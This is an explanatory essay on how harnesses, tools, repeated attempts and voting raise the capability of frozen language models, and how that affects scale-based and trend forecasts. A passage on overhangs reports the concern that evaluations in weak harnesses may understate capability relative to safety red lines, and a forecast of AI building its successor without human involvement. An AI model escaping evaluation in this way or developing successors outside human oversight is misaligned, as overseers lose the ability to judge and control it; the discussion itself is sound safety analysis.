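# Capability gains from new systems built around unchanged AI models, and how to forecast them

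## Frozen models, harnesses and forecasts based on scale

An AI product such as a coding assistant combines a trained language model with ordinary software. The model takes in text and produces text. The software selects the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, stores intermediate work and determines when to stop. Developers can improve the product by training a better model or by rebuilding the software around the same model. Some researchers argue that rebuilding the software alone can produce large jumps in capability from existing parts, such as search tools, notes, tests and repeated attempts. The argument matters to people who forecast AI progress from the size of training runs, because such a jump needs no new training run.

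### Pretraining and later training

A language model is a large network whose numerical weights turn an input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, which is long and expensive, the network processes an enormous body of text, and the adjustments raise the probability of the tokens that came next. The resulting network is the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

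Developers score a base model by its prediction loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's overall loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better. OpenAI computes it on a fixed sample of its own code, kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 40%, so small differences in loss can go with large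 differences in usefulness.

After pretraining, developers keep adjusting the weights. In fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. In Raschka's rough account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

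### Two meanings of "frozen"

A frozen model, in the strict sense used from here on, is one whose weights do not change at all. If a system calls several models, the weights of all of them must stay fixed. People also use "frozen" loosely for a system that keeps the same base model but trains it further with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

These meanings differ enough to make an estimate badly wrong. Anthropic has published capability scores for several models next to their pretraining losses, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has about 0.902. On Anthropic's capability index they score 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876, but scores only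 137.

GPT-4o and o3 have near-equal losses, which makes better text prediction an unlikely source of the 22-point difference but does not prove that they share a base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning changes the weights, the 22 points are not evidence of what assembly can do with an unchanged model. Reinforcement learning also requires training compute and access to the weights, whereas anyone who can send text to a model can build new software around it. Counting the results of further training as the results of assembly therefore overstates both how much assembly can do and how widely available it is.

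The same confusion can arise over whole periods. OpenAI's loss figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. This is good evidence that pretraining explains only part of the progress, but it is very little evidence about how much the surrounding software contributed.

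### What a harness contains

Engineers call the surrounding software a harness, or a scaffold. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems, define an agent based on a language model as a pair, model plus harness, and divide the harness into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns logs, files or screenshots into input the model can use
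- a context manager, which selects what goes into each input
- a control loop, which schedules steps, retries and stopping
- an action interface, which turns the model's output into operations
- a store for state and finished work
- a layer for verification and governance, which runs tests and enforces permissions

Suppose an online shop accepts the discount code SPRING10 but ignores spring10, and an agent is given the bug to fix. The harness sends the model the bug report and a list of allowed actions: open a file, edit a file, finish. The model outputs only text, in this case a line of reasoning ("the checkout code probably compares the codes") and a request to open the checkout file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The comparison turns out to be in a different file, so the model requests that one. After a few more rounds, the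 model requests an edit and writes that it has finished, and the harness stops. This cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result is the simplest agent loop, often known as ReAct.

The simple loop has weak points. In a project with a thousand files, for example, the model has to guess which one to open, so the developer adds a search tool. The model can then search for "discount" and get a short list of every line that contains it.

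On a longer job, the conversation may outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. The developer therefore adds a memory file where the model writes down what it has found ("comparison is in the pricing file; the email module uses the same function"). After the harness drops the older messages, it includes these notes in later inputs.

Next, the developer has the harness run the shop's existing tests after every edit. One test fails because the model's fix converts all codes to upper case, including gift-card codes, which are case-sensitive. The harness adds the error message to the next input, so the model can now correct a mistake it previously had no information about. Finally, the developer allows a second attempt. If the tests still fail after twenty steps, the harness restores the original files, starts again, and keeps whichever version passes.

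The weights are identical throughout. Only the input and what happens to the output change, and a fixed network produces different probabilities from different inputs. According to Guo and colleagues, this separation of model from runtime is why changing the harness can improve task performance while the model stays the same. That improvement is the system-level gain. The tests in the example act as a verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges whether a proposed answer is right. A verifier can be wrong. If nobody had written a test for gift cards, the harness would have accepted the broken fix.

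The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. Guo and colleagues describe developers who train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights of newer models. When a later model does by itself what a harness used to do for an earlier one, the model has absorbed the harness's contribution, and the same harness may add much less.

### One attempt and many attempts

A second attempt raises a question of counting. The share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt is pass@1. The share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts is pass@k. For tasks on which each independent attempt has a 30% chance:

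pass@1 = 0.30, or 30%
pass@5 = 1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

Real tasks are less uniform, which greatly affects how much repeated attempts can help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs each task in its main test suite six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it has an even chance on each attempt at a mixed task and would never solve the tasks it failed all six times. Then pass@1 is 50%, pass@5 is about 66%, and no number of attempts would raise the success rate above 67%. If the agent had an even chance on every task, pass@5 would be 97%.

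Raising the success rate on the mixed tasks is elicitation, while solving tasks from the group that always failed would be expansion. Six failures don't establish that a task is out of reach, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail six times in a row about three times in four. Pass@k only measures whether at least one of k attempts was correct, so a user who needs one answer still needs a verifier that can pick it out.

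### Forecasting from scale

A scale-only forecast predicts capability from training compute, model size or data alone. The usual version has two steps. The forecaster first estimates the training compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and converts it into a prediction loss with a scaling law, a curve fitted to earlier and usually smaller runs. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

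where *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and α come from the fit. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the removable part of the loss by about 11%. The forecaster then converts loss into a benchmark score, with another curve fitted to models for which both numbers exist.

Loss can be predicted from compute fairly reliably. Predicting scores from loss is less reliable, partly because models with the same loss can have very different scores if their later training differs, as the figures for GPT-4o and o3 show. Scores on many benchmarks are also already close to the maximum. Guo and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3.1. Its 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, against 7.0 million for the 70-billion-parameter model, and scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school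 mathematics problems.

Raw compute is also a flawed input because training methods improve. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If new methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 10²⁶. The post's author, giving a personal view rather than the group's, guesses that efficiency grows by a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, a very wide range for a rate that compounds annually. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the recipes and datasets of successive years and found gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model changes between 2019 and 2025. If these gains multiply, the total is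 about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations and covered only pretraining, so they do not refute the higher estimate, but they show how much such estimates depend on what is included.

The correction is significant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A forecaster who looked only at raw compute would have underrated them. But effective compute, as usually defined, covers only training, so it leaves out improvements from a better harness. To include them, a forecaster has to express the harness's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it.

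Pretraining can still produce gains too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the losses of OpenAI's models by release date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who stopped tracking loss after the flat years would have missed this acceleration.

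### Forecasting from a trend

A trend forecast starts from the other end. It extends the past record of measured performance, whatever caused the performance to rise. The best-known record uses METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and then fits, for each agent, an S-shaped curve to the agent's results. In simplified form the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

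P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite.

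A forecaster needs a doubling time to extend the trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original figure of about 7 months with about 3.5 months for more recent models. Over 14 months, a 2-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one.

Such a record can include gains from better harnesses without identifying them, because METR tests a model together with a harness and chooses a suitable one on a separate set of practice tasks. The record therefore does not separate the causes of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were expanding reinforcement learning and spending more compute on each answer. An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five submissions of code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests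 that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such a setting. The lack of tools may also have mattered, but the trend line alone cannot show whether it did.

A forecast based only on scale has no separate variable for the harness. The harness still affects the forecast, because every score used to fit the curve from loss to score came from a model running in a particular harness. Changing the harness may shift that curve while compute, loss and weights stay the same, and the forecast would miss any resulting improvement.

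## The claim and what would prove it wrong

A forecast with no variable for the harness goes badly wrong only if better harnesses can produce large gains. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. Capable parts already exist, such as models, search tools, memory files, tests and methods for dividing up a task.
2. Developers have tried only a small share of the possible combinations.
3. Some untried combinations are much better than the best ones in use.
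4. Finding them is cheap compared with training a new model.

If all four premises hold, an unchanged model could quickly become much more capable. The first two are hard to dispute. Twenty parts that a developer can include or leave out give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, without counting different orders or settings. The other two premises are disputed. Economists have worked on a similar argument about inventions since the 1990s, and their models show what must be true for the argument to hold.

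### Recombination in economics

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to create new ones. Each successful combination becomes a part for later combinations, which increases the number of combinations possible.

Suppose a team starts with 20 parts, tests every pair, and finds that one pair in ten works well enough to serve as a new part. The 190 pairs yield 19 new parts. The resulting 39 parts form 551 untested pairs, which yield about 55 more parts, and the next round has 3,630 untested pairs. But if the team can test only 200 pairs a round, it gains about 20 parts a round, however many pairs remain. Weitzman likewise concluded that economic growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form than by the ability to generate them.

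The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a broader account of the same process. In *The Nature of Technology*, he describes invention as solving a problem by combining existing pieces, and the results can become building blocks for further technologies. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) makes two qualifications. First, most new technologies serve only their own purpose and never become building blocks, much like a harness that helps on a single benchmark. Second, some building blocks come from using newly discovered phenomena, so existing parts are not the only source of progress. Training a new model may play a similar role in AI, by supplying a part that no arrangement of the old ones could replace.

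### How good is the best combination?

George Akerlof, another economist, is said to have objected that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) accepts this and focuses on the best combination, since nobody has to use the others. Jones models the value of each combination as an independent random draw. The value of the best one then depends on the number of draws, *K*, and on how quickly combinations become rarer as their value rises (the tail of the distribution).

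Take an exponential tail, where the share of combinations with a value above *x* is e^(−x). Among *K* combinations, about K · e^(−x) exceed *x*. The best one lies near the point where this number falls to one:

K · e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln K

With *n* parts, K = 2ⁿ and ln K = n · ln 2, or about 0.69n. The best combination therefore has a value of about 13.9 with 20 parts and about 27.7 with 40. Going from 20 parts to 40 doubles the best value, even though it multiplies the number of combinations by about a million.

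A Pareto tail is heavier, with a share of x^(−β) above *x*. The same reasoning gives x = K^(1/β) = 2^(n/β), which grows exponentially with the number of parts. The table applies this calculation to four tails, and its first column of numbers shows the best of 1,000 combinations picked at random.

| Share of combinations above *x* | Best of 1,000 | Best of all, 20 parts | Best of all, 40 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
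| Gompertz, very thin: e^(−(eˣ − 1)) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Weibull, similar to a normal distribution: e^(−x²) | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Exponential: e^(−x) | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| Pareto with β = 2: x^(−2) | 32 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 |

The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row. Premise 3 is a claim about which row describes AI systems. The best untried combination is barely better than what a modest search has already found if the tail is very thin, but could be better by a factor of 32 if the tail is Pareto.

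Jones thinks thin tails fit the economy as a whole better. With thin tails, each improvement is small, so steady growth needs more and more inventions, whereas the larger improvements from heavy tails can sustain it with a constant flow. US inventors received around 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which looks like the heavy-tailed case, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by analyzing patent text, increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Legal changes have made patents hard to compare over time, and none of this is direct evidence about harnesses.

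The choice of unit also matters. If the logarithm of an agent's time horizon has an exponential tail, the time horizon itself has a Pareto tail, so the same set of harnesses can show modest growth in the logarithm and explosive growth in the time horizon. Success rates have a different problem, because they cannot exceed 100% whatever the underlying distribution.

### How many combinations can anyone test?

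The table's first column of numbers shows a limit on all of this. With 20 parts and an exponential tail, testing 1,000 combinations gives 6.9, against 13.9 for testing all of them. It is encouraging that a thousandth of the tests yields half of the best possible value, but getting the other half takes a thousand times as many tests. Adding parts without running more tests does not help, because a team that tests 1,000 random combinations can expect 6.9 whether it has 20 parts or 40.

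Improvements also become rarer. After *K* random tests, the chance that the next combination beats the best so far is about 1 in *K*. Jones shows that this holds for any continuous distribution, so a heavy tail makes improvements bigger but no more frequent.

Premise 4 requires testing to be cheap, but the cost depends on the task. If testing one harness takes 500 tasks at $1 each, testing a thousand harnesses costs $500,000. The GPU time to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But testing all million combinations would cost over $500 million. If the tasks are long and cost $50 each, testing even a thousand harnesses costs $25 million. The premise is therefore weakest for long, complex work, where a large jump in capability would matter most.

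Developers do not pick combinations at random. Jones faces the same difficulty, because the model assumes that researchers can evaluate a rapidly growing number of recipes. Jones answers that people may reject bad recipes quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad lines of play. If developers could discard 99% of combinations without testing them and without losing the best, 1,000 tests would be as effective as 100,000 random ones and reach 11.5. Automated search could also raise the number of tests.

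The assumption of independent draws is more doubtful. Two harnesses that differ by one sentence in a prompt will usually perform alike, so a million combinations contain far fewer than a million independent chances of success. This lowers the value of the best combination, but it also makes searching easier, because a good harness is a sign that similar ones are worth testing. Jones leaves correlated draws to later research.

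### Unhobbling, overhang and Lego

The best-known version of the argument in AI is "unhobbling". In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) uses the word for improvements that release capabilities a model already has, often with a fraction of the compute used in pretraining. The standard example is a difficult mathematics problem, which a model does badly on when it has to answer immediately, while the same model does much better when a prompt tells it to work step by step.

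Aschenbrenner's other examples include software harnesses, tools and longer context windows, but also reinforcement learning from human feedback and other training after pretraining, so his list fits only the loose sense of "frozen". On METR's tasks, for example, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and later systems built on the same base model scored nearly 40%. The first 15 points came from further training. The rest came from a mixture of training, tools and harness, so the harness contributed somewhere between nothing and almost 20 points. The evidence is cleaner on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where GPT-3.5 in a simple harness did better than GPT-4 without one.

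The essay also estimates the size of a possible jump. In 2024 GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, roughly equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play had the same effect as 10 times more during training. At that rate, 10,000 times more reasoning would be worth roughly 1,000 times more pretraining compute, similar to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The extrapolation is bold because most work lacks the unambiguous outcome of a Hex game. Aschenbrenner expected that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to use the extra tokens. The reasoning models that followed did bring large gains, but through training that changed the weights.

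Others call this unused potential an overhang. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones) uses the word for a period when people could already build transformative AI but have not realised it. When someone does realise it, the result is much more capable than anyone expected. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (Alfour, 2025) applies the idea to existing models. When OpenAI released GPT-3, most of its now-known capabilities were still undiscovered, and people found them through years of prompting, building and study. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has explored the current one as thoroughly.

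Alfour's main concern is safety. Many safety policies set a red line, a level of capability at which developers must stop or add protections. If an evaluator tests a model in a poor harness, the model may already be past the line when the test shows it only approaching. For the argument to hold, the overhang only has to be larger than the safety margin. When a commenter asked what could bring out the hidden capabilities, Alfour listed prompting, scaffolding and sampling, but also fine-tuning.

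Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), concluding that all the engineering pieces for automating the production of today's AI systems are in place. He gives a chance of over 60% that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity, because researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. On this view, AI can advance the field even without radical new ideas, which Clark doubted it could produce. AI's proofs of famous conjectures later in 2026 have weakened that doubt.

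Most of Clark's evidence compares different models, though. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% with GPT-4o in 2024 to 95.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. New models may explain most of that rise. In one of the pieces, fine-tuning small models, AI agents still achieved only about half the improvement that human researchers had. Clark's assembled system would also produce a newly trained model. The argument supports faster AI progress through recombination, but it does not show how much capability a new system can add to a frozen model.

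Some developers' claims are closer to the strict version. Sakana AI's *Trinity* distributes work among several existing models. It did better than any of them alone on average across four kinds of task it had not been trained for. The company presents this as an alternative to relying only on ever larger single models. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) go further in one respect in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, writing that systems built around a model can let it perform entirely new tasks.

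### The sceptics' case

Sceptics first argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model most of what an elaborate harness would add. A developer can give the model a few general tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and train it on thousands of tasks. In a reply to Alfour's post, one commenter noted that Claude 4 Opus with only a command line solved 67% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 74% for a fuller system. The fuller system removed about a fifth of the failures, which is useful but hardly amounts to a hidden generation of progress.

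The same commenter said that METR's researchers put a lot of effort into improving harnesses on METR's own tasks. They beat many commercial harnesses but gained little compared with waiting six months for the AI companies to train better models. This is fairly strong evidence, since METR could measure its progress directly and had a strong incentive to succeed. But its tasks resembled SWE-bench, and AI companies had concentrated their training on that kind of work.

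Another objection is that weak parts do not combine well. If a job has ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the job 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. Checks can help the weaker model only if they catch its mistakes and it sometimes produces a correct step. Commenters reported failures that looked like a lack of raw intelligence, such as on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code with complicated logic. Such failures also challenge treating combinations as random draws, because every combination uses the same model. If that model cannot do an essential step, all million combinations may fail.

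The harness that works best on a task often contains detailed instructions from someone who has studied the task. Part of the improvement then comes from that person's intelligence, and the developer has to repeat this work for the next task.

The sceptics in this exchange conceded that messier work may have more room for improvement, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to missing tools and instructions. One sceptic also thought that spending vast sums on computation when a model is used might bring capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but that the cost would make this impractical. This is a large concession, because the cost may not matter to anyone with enough money and a sufficiently important task.

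When pressed for examples, Alfour said that in three years people will know how to do much more with today's models, just as they now know more than they did three years ago. This is plausible, but no failure today could count as evidence against it. To be testable, the claim needs to state how large the gain will be and by what date.

### Three versions and how to refute them

| Version | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
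|---|---|---|
| Weak | Better harnesses give useful gains with an unchanged model | On new tasks in several fields, the best harnesses do no better than a simple loop with the same budget |
| Middle | The gains are as large as those from a new generation of models | In the best available harness, year-old models make up less than half of their gap to current models |
| Strong | Harness improvements sustain rapid progress with no new model | A year of well-funded work on one frozen model brings steadily shrinking gains |

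The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but a forecaster has to fix them before seeing the results.

The weak version is the hardest to refute because it concerns the best harnesses, so finding many bad ones would not disprove it. The old and new harnesses must be compared on equal budgets, because a new harness given five attempts could beat an old one given a single attempt just by having more tries. The SWE-bench figures already support this version if the two systems had similar budgets.

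The right test of the middle version, suggested by a commenter on Alfour's post, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with maximum effort. Suppose a year-old model solves 40% of a set of new tasks in a simple loop and a current model solves 60%. If the best harness raises the old model to 45%, it closes a quarter of the gap and the middle version fails. At 55% it closes three quarters. The second part of the test is to give the current model the same harness. If it rises to 75%, the harness was worth most of a generation, but waiting for the new model still gains 20 points, as before. GPT-3.5's result on HumanEval passes the first part, but only on one set of short problems.

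The strong version requires repeated gains. Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.5 to 7 months, which multiplies them by roughly 3 to 11 in a year. Changes to the harness alone would have to produce similar growth while the model stays frozen. If the time horizons that different harnesses produce have an exponential tail, each doubling of the best result requires squaring the number of harnesses tested, for example from a thousand to a million, then to a trillion. The strong version therefore requires a heavier tail, or a system that gets much better at searching for harnesses as it improves.

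A comment on *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* sketches such a feedback loop. It argues that changes made after pretraining are lightweight and fast, so a system could improve itself repeatedly without waiting for a large training run. But the comment includes changes to the weights, and it acknowledges that such methods have so far levelled off. Aschenbrenner expected that an AI able to do a remote worker's job would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. Neither source supports the strong version of the claim for a strictly frozen model.

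Forecasters can look for signs of failure before a full year has passed. Developers can plot the best time horizon so far against the number of harnesses they have tested. If every tenfold increase in tests adds the same number of minutes, even steady improvement requires ten times as many tests for each equal gain. The strong version of the claim then fails unless testing becomes cheaper or better targeted as fast as the required number of tests grows.

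## How a fixed model can do more inside a larger system

If a frozen model gains capability in a new harness, the gain has to come from something the harness supplies, such as information the model lacks, more attempts, a way to correct mistakes, or memory for a long search. Each of these can turn failures into successes only under certain conditions, and those conditions largely determine which claims of a large jump are plausible.

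### Outside information and exact tools

A model cannot answer a question about a file that a colleague edited this morning from its weights alone, however long it reasons. A tool that opens the file puts the answer in the model's input, which makes the task easy.

Other tools take over operations that a model performs unreliably. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. The models had to write out the whole board after every move. When copying a long block of red pieces, OpenAI's o4-mini often left one out. A simple program copies a block of any length correctly. Pushkin and Abbé banned tools to measure the models' own reliability, but they cite earlier evidence that models that cannot write out a puzzle solution move by move can still write a program that generates it.

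A tool carries out even mistaken requests, so the model has to call the tool when it needs it, ask for the right thing and interpret the result correctly. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a system for AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Every attempt could run Python code, yet the system averaged 39.3 correct answers. Python can solve an equation exactly, but that doesn't help if the model has set up the wrong equation.

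### Many attempts and a way to choose

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, pass@k is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. Real models also solve more problems when given more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000 attempts.

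The harness still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of being right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts produce about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass. The harness then returns a right answer about half the time, and more attempts do not change that proportion. Repeated attempts help most where a check almost never passes a wrong answer, as with a formal proof or a thorough set of software tests.

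Where no such check exists, the harness can take a majority vote, which works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Voting has raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this gain to wrong attempts failing in different places. But a vote cannot select a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. In the MATH experiments, voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) both fell further behind the perfect-verifier result as the number of attempts grew.

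In the AIMO 3 competition, Nitarach's system made eight attempts at each problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and chose an answer by weighted vote. Its best score in 21 runs was 42 out of 50. According to the competition's organisers, the same model solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. A better verifier could therefore raise the score by several problems, though part of the difference comes from making 20 attempts instead of eight.

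Nitarach also tried to make the votes more varied by giving the attempts different prompts, such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first". No variant reliably beat the original, and most changed the score by only a few points, whereas switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered it by about eight. It is unclear why the prompts didn't help. Nitarach argues that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, because the estimated correlation was negative in all 19 usable cases. But for any problem with both successes and failures among *N* attempts, the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts, whatever the votes were. It also leaves out problems on which every attempt failed, where shared errors would matter most.

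### Splitting a task and correcting errors

Errors compound over a long task, as in the sceptics' ten-step example. At 99% per step, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6%

Repeating the whole task three times and taking a majority does not help, because at least two of the three attempts are right only about 30% of the time. It works much better to vote after every step. With three independent tries, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

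0.99³ + 3 · 0.99² · 0.01 ≈ 99.97%

The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. By making three times as many calls to the same model, the harness turns a system that usually fails into one that rarely fails.

The gain from voting depends on the tries making different mistakes. Suppose all three tries share half of the errors. On 0.5% of steps, all three make the same mistake, and voting can't correct it. The remaining errors are independent, and voting removes nearly all of them. Each step is then right about 99.49% of the time, so the whole 100-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. A thousand tries per step would hardly help, because the shared errors alone limit success to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 60.6%.

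*Odds Law* (2026) contains a general version of this limit. With unlimited voters, the error rate of a majority vote equals the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation that never pushes the voters below even odds only slows the vote down. Nitarach gives a common approximation for how much it slows down, in which *N* votes with an average error correlation of ρ are worth

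N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3.

Repeated runs of one model often share errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. A vote among five answers corrected the answer to only 18 questions, because when the model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.38 on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.54 of a single ordinary call. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way.

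Turning on a model's reasoning can make its wrong answers more alike, so that agreement among its answers is weaker evidence that they are right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning may still improve accuracy.

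The 36.6% figure also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax task with five required parts, where misclassifying a sale can lead to both the wrong tax rate and the wrong exemption. More whole tasks succeed than multiplication predicts if errors are concentrated in the same difficult cases, but fewer succeed if passing work between agents creates new errors.

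### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

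The harness made a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The harness kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

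1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. In preliminary tests it got 0.22% of moves wrong, or about one in 450. The table shows the formula's results at that error rate.

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.22% | practically zero |
| 2 | about 5 in a million | 0.6% |
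| 3 | about 1 in 100 million | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. At the same error rate, a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves.

The projected cost was about $3,500 for a little over three million calls. In the projections, cost depends strongly on the error rate. GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per token, but it got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29, at a total cost of about $41,900. The openly available gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, at about $1,700. Splitting the task finely also lowers the projected cost. By the paper's cost formula, a model with a 1% error rate would cost more than a hundred times as much if each call had to produce 500 moves instead of one, because whole sequences of 500 would rarely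 match.

The harness also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them did little to lower the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

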